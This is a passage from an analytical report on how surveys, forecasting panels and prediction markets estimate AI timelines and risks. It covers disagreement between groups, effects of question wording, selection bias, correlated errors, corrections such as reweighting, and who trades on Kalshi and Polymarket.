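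The groups differed far more on policy than in their forecasts. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the public and 17% of researchers thought developers should never build such systems. In the economic survey, 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee, although their growth forecasts were similar.

### Disagreement inside a group

If profession explains so little of the spread in forecasts, most of it must come from disagreement within professions or from each person's own uncertainty. Statisticians can separate the two. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI around 2035 and another around 2045, each with a standard deviation of five years. The average variance within a person is 5² = 25. The variance between their central dates, which lie five years either side of 2040, is also 25. Personal uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half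 of the total variance.

LEAP's organisers asked for a low, middle and high estimate on each question, fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and pooled the results. Among experts, uncertainty within individuals made up 49% of the variation and disagreement between them made up 51%. Among the public, uncertainty within individuals made up only 37%, so members of the public disagreed more with one another relative to their own uncertainty. Experts can still disagree very widely. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less.

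Karger and colleagues found much less disagreement among economists, relative to their uncertainty. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation in forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty and 16% from disagreement between them. The questionnaire prominently displayed the long history of economic growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have relied on it too heavily. Disagreement accounted for more of the variation where history was less helpful, reaching 40% for forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050.

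Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the likelihood of rapid AI progress accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about what growth would be in a given scenario accounted for 16.1%. They were testing a 2025 argument by Cunningham that forecasters agree about economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they found the opposite. Economists did differ about AI, with the middle half putting the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. But they expected even rapid progress to add less than one percentage point to growth, so changing its probability barely changed their forecasts.

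One weakness of this finding is that each scenario combined progress in research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two economists who both assumed "rapid" progress may have pictured AI with different abilities. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics could then be disagreement about AI. The finding also doesn't explain why people disagree about the date of AGI, since that disagreement is about the pace of progress itself.

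AI researchers seem only partly aware of how much they disagree. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of the respondents how much their view of when human-level AI would arrive differed from the typical researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much", although individual forecasts were spread over many decades.

### The gap on extinction

Groups of forecasters differ most about the risk of extinction. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The two groups' estimates were barely closer after five months of debate.

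The gap between the groups more likely came from different starting assumptions than from one group knowing something the other didn't, because months of discussion should have closed more of a gap in knowledge. Argument rarely changes assumptions such as how much weight to give a chain of reasoning about technology that does not yet exist. Recruitment probably contributed too, because many of the experts already worked on existential risk.

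Rewards for accuracy also give forecasters little reason to change their forecasts on a question like this. If AI does not cause extinction, the Brier score is 0.0009 for a 3% forecast and 0.00001 for a 0.38% forecast. Both are close to perfect, so decades without a catastrophe would barely show which group was more accurate.

The groups disagree differently about smaller disasters. In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a slightly higher probability than experts did to a harmful event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different experts and took place four years apart, but it suggests that superforecasters doubt the extreme outcomes rather than AI's dangers in general.

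### Exposure to arguments about risk

Field looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements by asking people with a background in machine learning or AI safety how strongly they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field calls these two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

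The outlooks come from correlations between answers, so the respondents could just as well lie along a continuous range as fall into two camps. Field also did not ask for dates or probabilities.

Profession mattered little in Field's survey either, with one exception. The average answers of academics and industry staff never differed by more than 0.43 points. But on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. The safety researchers' average probably comes from only seven people, but the 1.7-point gap between them and academics is large on a five-point scale. The gap is unsurprising, because people who think the risks are overstated rarely choose to work on them.

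Field also tested how well people knew ideas from the AI safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The contrast was sharper for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

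Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But worried people are more likely to seek that research out, and the survey's experiment gives his reading little support. Each respondent read one of four short texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about powerful technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Average answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading is also a much weaker test than years of exposure.

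In a far larger sample, Grace and colleagues found a link between thinking about AI risk and expecting catastrophe, but here too, people may have thought about the risk because they were already concerned.

### How much does wording matter?

Surveys that give two versions of a question to random halves of the same sample make it possible to compare the gaps between groups with the effect of wording. The halves are alike on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Gaps between groups are harder to explain, because economists and computer scientists, for example, differ in many ways besides their training.

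The biggest wording effect comes from asking when AI could perform all *tasks* or all *occupations*. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for occupations was 69 years later than for tasks. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 77 years in the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put an even chance of AI performing all tasks at 45 years and all occupations at 122.

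Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to the occupations and tasks questions differed, but they suggest several possible reasons. People who got the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected machines to take over last. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or thought about when machines would actually be adopted, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

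The wording matters much less for early dates. In 2023, forecasts reached a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the medians. The wording is therefore less of a concern for a reader who mainly wants to know whether human-level AI could come soon than for one who quotes the median.

Forecasts can also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, although nobody knows which is more accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports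 a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also found that forecasts of human-level AI depended on the format. However, Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in forecasts of subjective experience in AI.

| Source of the difference | Forecast | Even-chance dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording: tasks or occupations | AI outperforms humans, 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |
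| Format: asking for years or probabilities | AI outperforms humans at every task, same survey | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
| Time: asking in 2023 or 2022 | AI outperforms humans at every task, same survey series | 2047 and 2060 | 13 years |
| Region: first degree in Asia or elsewhere | AI outperforms humans at every task, 2023 survey | Not given separately | 11 years |
| Community: AGI conferences or other groups | Human-level AI, 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | 2040 and 2048–2050 | 8–10 years |
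| Expertise: experts or public | Eight-hour software tasks, 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | 2030 and 2037 | 7 years |
| Forecasting record: superforecasters or experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100, same survey | 2047 and 2050 | 3 years |
| Expertise: AI researchers or public | AI with subjective experience, 2024, Dreksler and colleagues | 2050 and 2050 | None |

The rows cover different events, so the gaps are only roughly comparable. For example, seven years is a large gap for an event that the experts expected in 2030, and three years is a small one for an event expected around 2050. Even so, the two largest gaps come from the questionnaire, and the third largest comes from the year people answered.

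AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations instead of choosing between the two wordings. In the pooled results, the median expert gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to do all tasks or all occupations by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. The same survey's headline result was an even chance by 2047.

### Which traits go with a forecast?

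Of the traits that researchers have tested properly, profession is the weakest predictor of people's AI forecasts. In LEAP, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and economists differed clearly from AI staff only when they had to assume rapid progress. In 2025, people with a record of accurate forecasting expected slower progress than others did, but by 2026 they no longer expected AGI to arrive later.

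Forecasters' community and prior exposure to arguments about AI risk are better predictors, especially for catastrophe. People at AGI conferences gave the earliest dates in the 2012–13 survey, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports the same pattern in its review of past surveys. AI experts in the 2022 tournament estimated a risk of extinction eight times as high as superforecasters did. Community and exposure are hard to separate because people learn the arguments in the communities that discuss AI risk most.

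Forecast dates differ somewhat by region. Researchers with a first degree from Asia gave earlier dates than others, but this may reflect their age, specialism or employer. The evidence on the public is narrower because LEAP, Karger and colleagues, and Dreksler and colleagues all surveyed Americans, whose expectations people in China or India may not share.

The comparisons by profession and expertise don't show whether men and women forecast differently. Karger and colleagues recorded the sex of their economists but reported their main forecasts by type of expertise. About 12 of the economists (17%) were women, so comparing the sexes in that sample could have revealed only a very large difference.

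## How does the mix of people change a median or average, and can it be corrected?

An unrepresentative sample skews an aggregate forecast only when people's willingness to take part is correlated with what they predict. Surveying too many people who fear AI would skew the forecast, but surveying too many left-handed AI researchers would not, because left-handed people presumably don't expect AGI any sooner than right-handed ones.

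### The size of the skew

Suppose that people of type v take part with probability π(v) and hold the belief h(v). The type could be a profession, a community or the time someone has spent reading about AI risk. Writing E for an average over the whole population, the population's mean belief is E[h]. Each type contributes to the sample in proportion to π, so the sample's mean is E[πh] / E[π]. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

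sample mean − population mean = Cov(π, h) / E[π]

The covariance, Cov(π, h), equals E[πh] − E[π]E[h], where E[π] is the expected response rate. It is positive if people who are more likely to answer also give higher forecasts, negative if they give lower ones, and zero if the two are unrelated. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) derives this result for election betting, along with a version for prices that also weights each person by the money they commit.

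In a hypothetical field, 10% of people see a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe and the other 90% see a 5% chance, so the true mean is 8.5%. If 45% of the worried group answer a survey but only 5% of the rest do, the two groups supply equal numbers of answers and the sample mean is 22.5%. The formula gives the same 14-point error. The covariance between response and forecast is 0.0126, and dividing it by the overall response rate of 0.09 gives 0.14.

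The median reacts differently, as other response ratios show:

| How much likelier worried people are to answer | Their share of the sample | Sample mean | Sample median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% | 8.5% | 5% |
| 3 times | 25% | 13.8% | 5% |
| 8 times | 47% | 21.5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 53% | 23.4% | 40% |
| 20 times | 69% | 29.1% | 40% |

The median stays at the correct 5% until the worried group makes up more than half the sample, then jumps to 40%. A few extreme answers have little effect on a median, but a large number of people from one end of the range can shift it a lot.

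Opinions in a real field are spread more evenly, so the median shifts gradually instead of jumping. If the half of a field with the higher forecasts is twice as likely to answer as the other half, the sample median falls at the field's 62.5th percentile. The field's true median is then at the 33rd percentile of the published answers, or at the 25th if the upper half is three times as likely to answer. In the economic survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of economists put the chance of rapid AI progress between 6.7% and 20%. The median for the profession would therefore be at least 6.7% unless the half with the higher forecasts was over three times as likely to take part. Readers can make this check only if the organiser publishes the quartiles as well as the median.

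By the same formula, an imbalance matters little when the groups give similar answers. Policy staff supply 35% of the expert answers in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), but the professions on the panel answer so similarly that a different share would barely change the result. Ties to communities that worry about AI matter much more for forecasts of catastrophe, where the gaps between groups are large. Professionals' beliefs can also depend on which group they belong to. Crane and Strumpf cite a study of professional economists in which those affiliated with the Republican Party forecast higher growth when a Republican was president, and were less accurate.

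### Why a bigger sample doesn't fix it

The number of participants doesn't appear in the covariance formula, so a large sample can still be skewed. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* predicted from more than two million replies to a postal survey that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in a landslide. Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues recount in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* that the magazine had mostly reached its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones. George Gallup and other pollsters came reasonably close with far smaller but representative samples.

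A much milder skew can also cancel the benefit of thousands of replies. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but 85% of the researchers invited didn't reply. If 31% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the published share would be about six points too high. A random sample of only 60 researchers who all replied would typically be off by about the same amount.

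A perfectly representative crowd has another limit, because its members make some of the same mistakes. Say that each forecaster's error has variance σ² and that the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The error of the average of n forecasts then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. If the errors were independent, it would be σ² / n. So n forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range of r in human crowds. At r = 0.2, the roughly 1,900 people behind Metaculus' "general AI" date are worth about 5 independent forecasters. The 105 people on its average AI question are worth 4.8, and ten people are worth 3.6. No crowd at that correlation can be worth more than 1/r, or 5. Even at r = 0.1, the 1,900 are worth only 10.

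If each person's date for AGI typically misses by ten years, the average of 1,900 independent guesses would miss by less than three months. If their errors were correlated at r = 0.2, the average would miss by about four and a half years.

Nobody can measure r for AGI dates yet, because no one knows how wrong each forecaster is. But r is unlikely to be low, since people who forecast AI read the same essays and follow the same measurements, and Metaculus shows its users the current forecast. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people's estimates became more alike after they saw other people's, which can make the crowd less accurate. Adding AI systems to the crowd may not help much. Spiro found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models from different companies, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

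Averaging is still worthwhile, though the evidence on how much it gains is mixed. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) analyzes decades of answers to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists about the US economy. The real crowd had only a moderate advantage over its members, whereas simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most individuals almost every time. The gain was larger in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual on the 38 questions settled so far. The median didn't beat an algorithm that extended the existing trend.

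### Changed minds or changed members

The mix of forecasters can also change over time, and this can look like a change of opinion. Suppose 60 forecasters on a platform expect AGI in 2040 and 40 expect it in 2028, so the median is 2040. After an impressive new model comes out, 30 enthusiasts join and all enter 2028. The median is now 2028, although nobody has changed their mind. On Metaculus, this could happen even without newcomers, because recent forecasts count for more. If only the enthusiasts update their forecasts, the sceptics' older ones lose influence.

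In election polls, a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion. In the 45 days before the 2012 US election, researchers ran a daily poll on Xbox, and many users answered repeatedly. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preferred candidate in the last month, and that two-thirds of the apparent swings came from changes in how many Democrats and Republicans answered. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reports the same pattern using several kinds of survey. Gelman explains that supporters are more willing to answer polls when their candidate is doing well, which makes a small change of opinion look like a large one. People who expect rapid AI progress may likewise be more willing to give forecasts after a striking result, but nobody seems to have tested this.

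A pollster who questions different people each week can't separate a change in opinion from a change in who answers, as YouGov points out. Surveys of AI researchers have the same problem. Their median date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the organisers invited a new list of authors each time. Researchers from the newly added venues gave similar answers, so a change in who was surveyed is a less likely explanation, but this doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds.

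The solution is to track the same people over time. In *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, Engelberg, Manski and Williams recommend this for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose membership keeps changing, and warn against reading its overall averages as a history of opinion. LEAP makes such tracking possible for AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 and spring 2026 to its question about AI's impact by 2040. The average rose, so at least some of them changed their minds. However, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-point scale, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a point.

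Following the same individuals over time has its own selection problem. LEAP had 399 experts and superforecasters at launch, so the 264 are about two-thirds of that number. If people who lost interest in AI were more likely to stop answering, the rise measured among the remaining members would be too large.

### Reweighting by known traits

The usual correction for a skewed sample is to count under-represented people more. An analyst divides the population into cells, for instance by age and sex, estimates the average answer in each cell, and weights each average by the cell's true share of the population. In the imaginary field above, the analyst would multiply the worried group's 40% by its real share of 10%, multiply the others' 5% by 90%, and add the results. The total is the correct 8.5%, however skewed the sample was.

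The Xbox poll of the 2012 US presidential election is a famous success in correcting an unrepresentative sample. Its 345,858 respondents were 93% men, compared with 47% of the electorate, and 65% were aged 18 to 29, compared with 19%. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost. Wang and colleagues sorted respondents into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The cells held about two people on average, too few for simple averages to be useful, so they used a statistical model that estimates sparse cells partly from similar ones. They then weighted each cell by its share of the 101,638 voters in the 2008 exit polls. On the day before the election, their estimate of the national vote was 0.6 percentage points off, and the median error across the states and the District of Columbia was 1.8 points.

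The method worked because the researchers knew which traits best predict a vote, above all party and past vote, and could find out how common each was in the electorate. Reweighting by age and sex alone assumes that young men who answer a poll on a games console think like those who don't. YouGov argues for weighting polls by past vote as well, to counter swings caused by changes in who answers.

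AI forecasts have no equivalent of the past vote, which election pollsters use to weight their samples. The best-known predictors of a person's forecast are their community and how much they have thought about AI risk, and nobody knows how these are distributed across the field. Analysts could weight by profession, country or career stage, but profession hardly predicts forecasts, and an AI researcher who ignores surveys may differ from one of the same age and nationality who answers them.

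The 2012–13 survey by Müller and Bostrom shows that reweighting can correct for uneven response rates, but only partly. People from AGI conferences gave the earliest dates and supplied a much larger share of the answers than of the invitations. Averaging the four groups' median dates by their shares of the answers gives about 2045, while weighting by their shares of the invitations gives about 2048. This small correction requires counting each respondent from the Greek AI association about six times as much as each one from the AGI conferences, although only 26 of the association's 250 members replied. Reweighting doesn't reveal what the other 224 think. It also treats the people invited as the population, when the mix of invitations reflected which lists the organisers had available.

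### Choosing the better forecasters

Another remedy is to give more weight to people with good track records, or to drop everyone else. A small crowd can be enough, as the formula for correlated errors shows. If the correlation between people's errors is r = 0.2, averaging ten people gives about 70% of the value of averaging 1,900. If the ten are individually about 15% more accurate than the rest, their average will be as accurate as the whole crowd's, provided their errors are no more correlated.

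A recent Metaculus contest between AI forecasting programs and ten professional forecasters shows how much adding weaker forecasters can worsen a combined prediction. The score measures how far a team is ahead of the professionals, in points per question, with zero meaning level. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten.

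But the organiser has to know who the better forecasters are. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* reports that psychological tests help predict people's future accuracy while their records are short, and that past accuracy becomes the better guide as results accumulate. Many panellists never build up a long record. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, found that when forecasters come and go, standard ways of estimating weights from past errors stop working, and the gaps can make the combined forecast considerably less accurate. They propose keeping equal weights and correcting the average for its past bias, or filling in the missing forecasts statistically.

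The difficulty is worse for AI because the questions that matter are still open, and accuracy on short-term questions may do little to predict accuracy on these. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so weighting by accuracy would barely change the combined risk estimates. Accuracy also varied little between groups, with the most and least accurate differing by only 0.18 standard deviations. Many of the settled questions concerned energy or weapons, and accuracy on those may not show who understands AI.

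### Pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1

Averages of probabilities are often too cautious. Suppose five forecasters start from an even chance, and each finds a different piece of evidence that moves them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone who had all five pieces would multiply the odds and reach about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%, but the average of the five forecasts is 70%. Some analysts therefore move the average away from 50%, for example by squaring the odds, which turns 70% into about 84%.

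But if the five forecasters had all read the same article, 70% would be the right answer and any adjustment would make it worse. The correct adjustment depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which nobody can observe directly. The overlap is probably large in AI forecasting, where people rely on the same public information.

Pushing a combined forecast toward 0% or 100% also does the most damage when the crowd is confident and wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They did so in July 2025. Squaring the odds would have cut the superforecasters' forecast to about 1 in 1,800 and the domain experts' from 8.6% to 0.9%.

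This remedy does not correct for an unrepresentative crowd, and it can magnify the effects of one. The tournament's AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI eight times as high as its superforecasters did. Squaring the odds widens that ratio to more than sixty to one, so the result depends even more on which group supplied the answers.

### Asking people to predict their peers

A survey can also ask respondents what they think others will answer. If the sample is self-selected and respondents picture their wider profession when they guess, their guesses will differ from the sample's own views.

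Election researchers use a related question when they ask people who they think will win. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild and Wolfers (2016) compare this with asking people how they will vote, and favour asking who will win. This can work partly because people know something about the views of friends and colleagues whom the pollster never reached.

In *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), 67 people with relevant expertise forecast the arrival of "digital minds", computer systems capable of subjective experience. They gave the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, then guessed the median answer of the other experts in their own field. Their pay depended partly on how accurate such guesses were.

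| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |

The AI experts underestimated their group's median by 18 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). One possible explanation is self-selection, which one participant raised in a comment about digital minds researchers. Caviola and Saad suggest that the experts may have thought they knew something their peers didn't, or that social pressure may have kept colleagues with similar views quiet.

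A larger 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues offers a rough check. Its median AI researcher gave a 25% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 and a 50% chance by 2050, which suggests about a third by 2040. That is close to the 32% that AI experts in Caviola and Saad's 2025 survey guessed their peers would give, and well below their own 50%. The definitions differ, since Caviola and Saad counted only systems with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, but also included simulated brains. The comparison is consistent with the 2025 survey having attracted people who expect such AI unusually early.

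The method can suggest a skew, but it doesn't give a corrected forecast. Replacing 50% with 32% would mean trusting people's guesses about their colleagues more than their considered views. The method also works only if participants don't allow for self-selection. Respondents who know what kind of person answers such surveys will guess the sample's median correctly, so the skew won't show up in their guesses.

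### Whose beliefs should count?

All of these corrections need a standard to correct towards. For an election poll, the obvious standard is the people who vote, because they decide the result. For a survey of national opinion, it is the national population, so Pew Research Center could draw its 2024 sample of the American public from a panel of randomly selected adults. Forecasts of AGI have no such obvious standard, because AI researchers' opinions don't determine when it will arrive. Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, it would only show what they believe, and they could still be wrong by decades.

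Organisers disagree about whom to ask for forecasts. They could ask everyone who publishes on AI, only people at the leading companies, who see unreleased models but have a financial interest in optimistic forecasts, or superforecasters, who have good records on other subjects. When a decision affects everyone, there is also a democratic case for including the public, but it supports giving people a say in what to do rather than treating their predicted dates as accurate.

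The hardest disagreement is over how to weight people who have thought a lot about AI risk. Most participants in the digital-minds survey had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad give three possible reasons why such people might hold distinctive views. People who already hold the views may join these communities, the communities may act as echo chambers that amplify the views, or members may have changed their minds in response to good arguments. In the first two cases, the analyst should give these people less weight. In the third, doing so would discount the best-informed answers. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, but a study that followed people from before they joined could at least show whether their views changed afterwards.

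### Checking whether the mix matters for a decision

A decision-maker can sometimes act without settling whose beliefs count. It may be enough to recompute the combined forecast under several plausible sets of weights and see whether any result crosses the threshold for acting. A weighted average of the groups' forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest, so the quickest check is to compare those two with the threshold.

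In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. A government that would prepare an emergency plan at any probability above 25% should therefore prepare one however these three groups are weighted.

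The weights matter more for the date by which AI will succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks. Suppose a regulator wants trained examiners in place before then. A cheap training programme would finish in 2033, so the regulator will pay for a faster one only if the forecast date is earlier. The table averages the medians reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Weights | Combined date | Which programme? |
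|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 2028 | Fast |
| Experts and superforecasters equally | 2029 | Fast |
| Experts only | 2030 | Fast |
| All three groups equally | 2032 | Fast |
| One vote per panellist, by panel size at launch | 2035 | Cheap |
| Public only | 2037 | Cheap |

Counting each person equally gives the public 78% of the weight, simply because the institute recruited about 1,400 members of the public and 399 others. If experts and superforecasters share the remaining weight equally, the regulator's choice changes only when the public gets at least half. Few people would defend giving the public that much weight in a technical forecast, so the regulator can reasonably choose the faster programme. A median date also leaves an even chance that the event comes earlier, which is another reason to choose the faster programme.

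The number of people invited from each group can decide a policy. Suppose an agency would fund a costly safeguard if the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 were at least 1%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put that probability at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. A weighted average of the two reaches 1% when the experts get about 24% of the weight. The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 32 AI experts, so weighting each group by its size gives 1.07%, and the agency would fund the safeguard. With five fewer experts, the average would be 0.99%, and it would not. The agency would do better to debate openly how much it trusts each group, or to look for a cheaper safeguard that is worth funding even at 0.38%.

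These checks take each group's median as given, although some members of each group are missing from it. *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) proposes a "total margin of error" that allows for people who don't respond. The same idea works for a survey of AI researchers. Suppose a ministry would act if at least a quarter of the field gave a 10% chance or more to an extremely bad outcome. In the 2023 survey, 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and 38% of those gave such a forecast, which is 5.7% of everyone contacted. To reach 25%, about 23% of the people who didn't respond would have to give the same forecast. A follow-up survey of a random sample of them would show whether they do.

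## Who trades on prediction markets, and whose money sets the price?

Traders on a prediction market set the weight of their own forecasts by choosing how much money to stake, so the typical user may have little influence on the price.

The two largest markets are Kalshi, which a US federal regulator oversees, and Polymarket, whose main site runs on cryptocurrency and is outside that regulator's control. *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) reports that their combined monthly volume rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, mostly because of sport. Volume can overstate how much traders spend. *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (Pew Research Center, 2026) counts each contract at the $1 it might pay, so someone who spends $5 on a hundred contracts at 5 cents adds $100 to the total. By that measure, sport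 has made up 80% of Kalshi's volume since July 2024 and 39% of Polymarket's. Politics made up 4% and 32%, and cryptocurrency 7% and 20%. All other subjects, including AI, made up roughly a tenth of the volume on each market.

### The traders

Kalshi's users are mostly male and mostly young. About 3 million of its 4 million active users are male, and six in ten users are aged 18 to 34, according to CBS News' *Prediction markets offer the lure of fast money*. Sports fans don't fully explain this. In the autumn of 2024, before Kalshi introduced sports trading, most of its business was the US election, and 86% of the election traders whose sex Crane and Strumpf could estimate were men. Half of the traders were under 30, compared with a fifth of American citizens old enough to vote. Men also traded larger sums and accounted for 97% of the money.

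Researchers know less about the people on Polymarket, who appear in its public records only as "wallets", accounts without names. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person can own several wallets and several people can share one. Crane and Strumpf cite an estimate that Americans supply about 30% of the site's volume, with a plausible range of 19% to 48%. Polls of Americans therefore probably miss the people behind most of the trading there.

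Those polls also disagree with one another. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *Most Americans see prediction markets as more like gambling than investing* (2026) reports that 4% of 2,363 adults (96 people) had used a prediction market in the previous six months, even though the poll oversampled young men. In Verasight's *Nearly nine in ten have never traded on event-contract platforms* (2026), 12% had traded at some point, but only 1% traded weekly. Harty and Cousens's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* (2026) puts regular or occasional users at 14% of registered voters. The share was 39% among men aged 18 to 34, 23% among women of the same age and 2% among Baby Boomers. A 2026 Scripps News poll found that 26% of men and 12% of women had bet on prediction markets.

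*Who Reports Using Polymarket?* (Huang and Dahlke, 2026) found that 15.7% of American adults said they used Polymarket. That would be about 40 million people, but *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) counted only 3.1 million wallets worldwide between November 2022 and August 2026, and the site's newer American version is much smaller. Some respondents may have counted looking at the odds as use. Others may have ticked boxes without reading, since only 49% of the self-described users answered a basic civics question correctly, compared with 82.5% of everyone else. If women answered carelessly about as often as men, that might explain why the survey found a small difference between the sexes (17.7% of men and 14.2% of women) while Kalshi's user figures show a large one.

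Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) used trading records to track 11,989 active accounts from 7 May to 19 June 2026. The median account made 46 trades on ten different days, and the average trade was worth $6.50. Of these accounts, 24% made fewer than ten trades and 11% made a thousand or more. Most accounts (58%) gained or lost less than $100.

The true median is probably lower than 46 because Pew found its accounts by collecting the 4,000 most recent trades on each of ten popular events. Frequent traders were far more likely to be included than occasional ones.

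The typical account with at least a thousand trades also lost money, around $140 over the six weeks. A third of these accounts lost more than $1,000, and 27% made more than $1,000.

Traders also tend to stick to one subject. In Pew's data, the median trader placed about three-quarters of their trades on a single topic, and those who focused on politics made only 13 trades, compared with 69 for those who focused on sport. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues looked at which subjects attract money from the same wallets. Within sport, 24 of 28 pairs of subjects shared more money than their size alone would predict, compared with only 2 of 104 pairs that joined a sporting subject to a non-sporting one. They tested this split after noticing it in the data, so it needs confirming, but it suggests that the traders behind prices on politics or technology are largely different people from those who bet on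 sport. Platform-wide averages, which sport dominates, may therefore describe them badly.

### How an order moves the price

Traders on these exchanges buy from and sell to one another. Each order specifies which contract the trader wants to buy or sell, how many, and at what price. An order book lists the orders that have not yet been matched.

Suppose the cheapest offers in the order book are 200 contracts at 31 cents, 500 at 33 cents and 1,000 at 36 cents. A buyer in a hurry takes the first 200 for $62 and the next 500 for $165. Spending $227 has raised the lowest price on offer from 31 to 36 cents.

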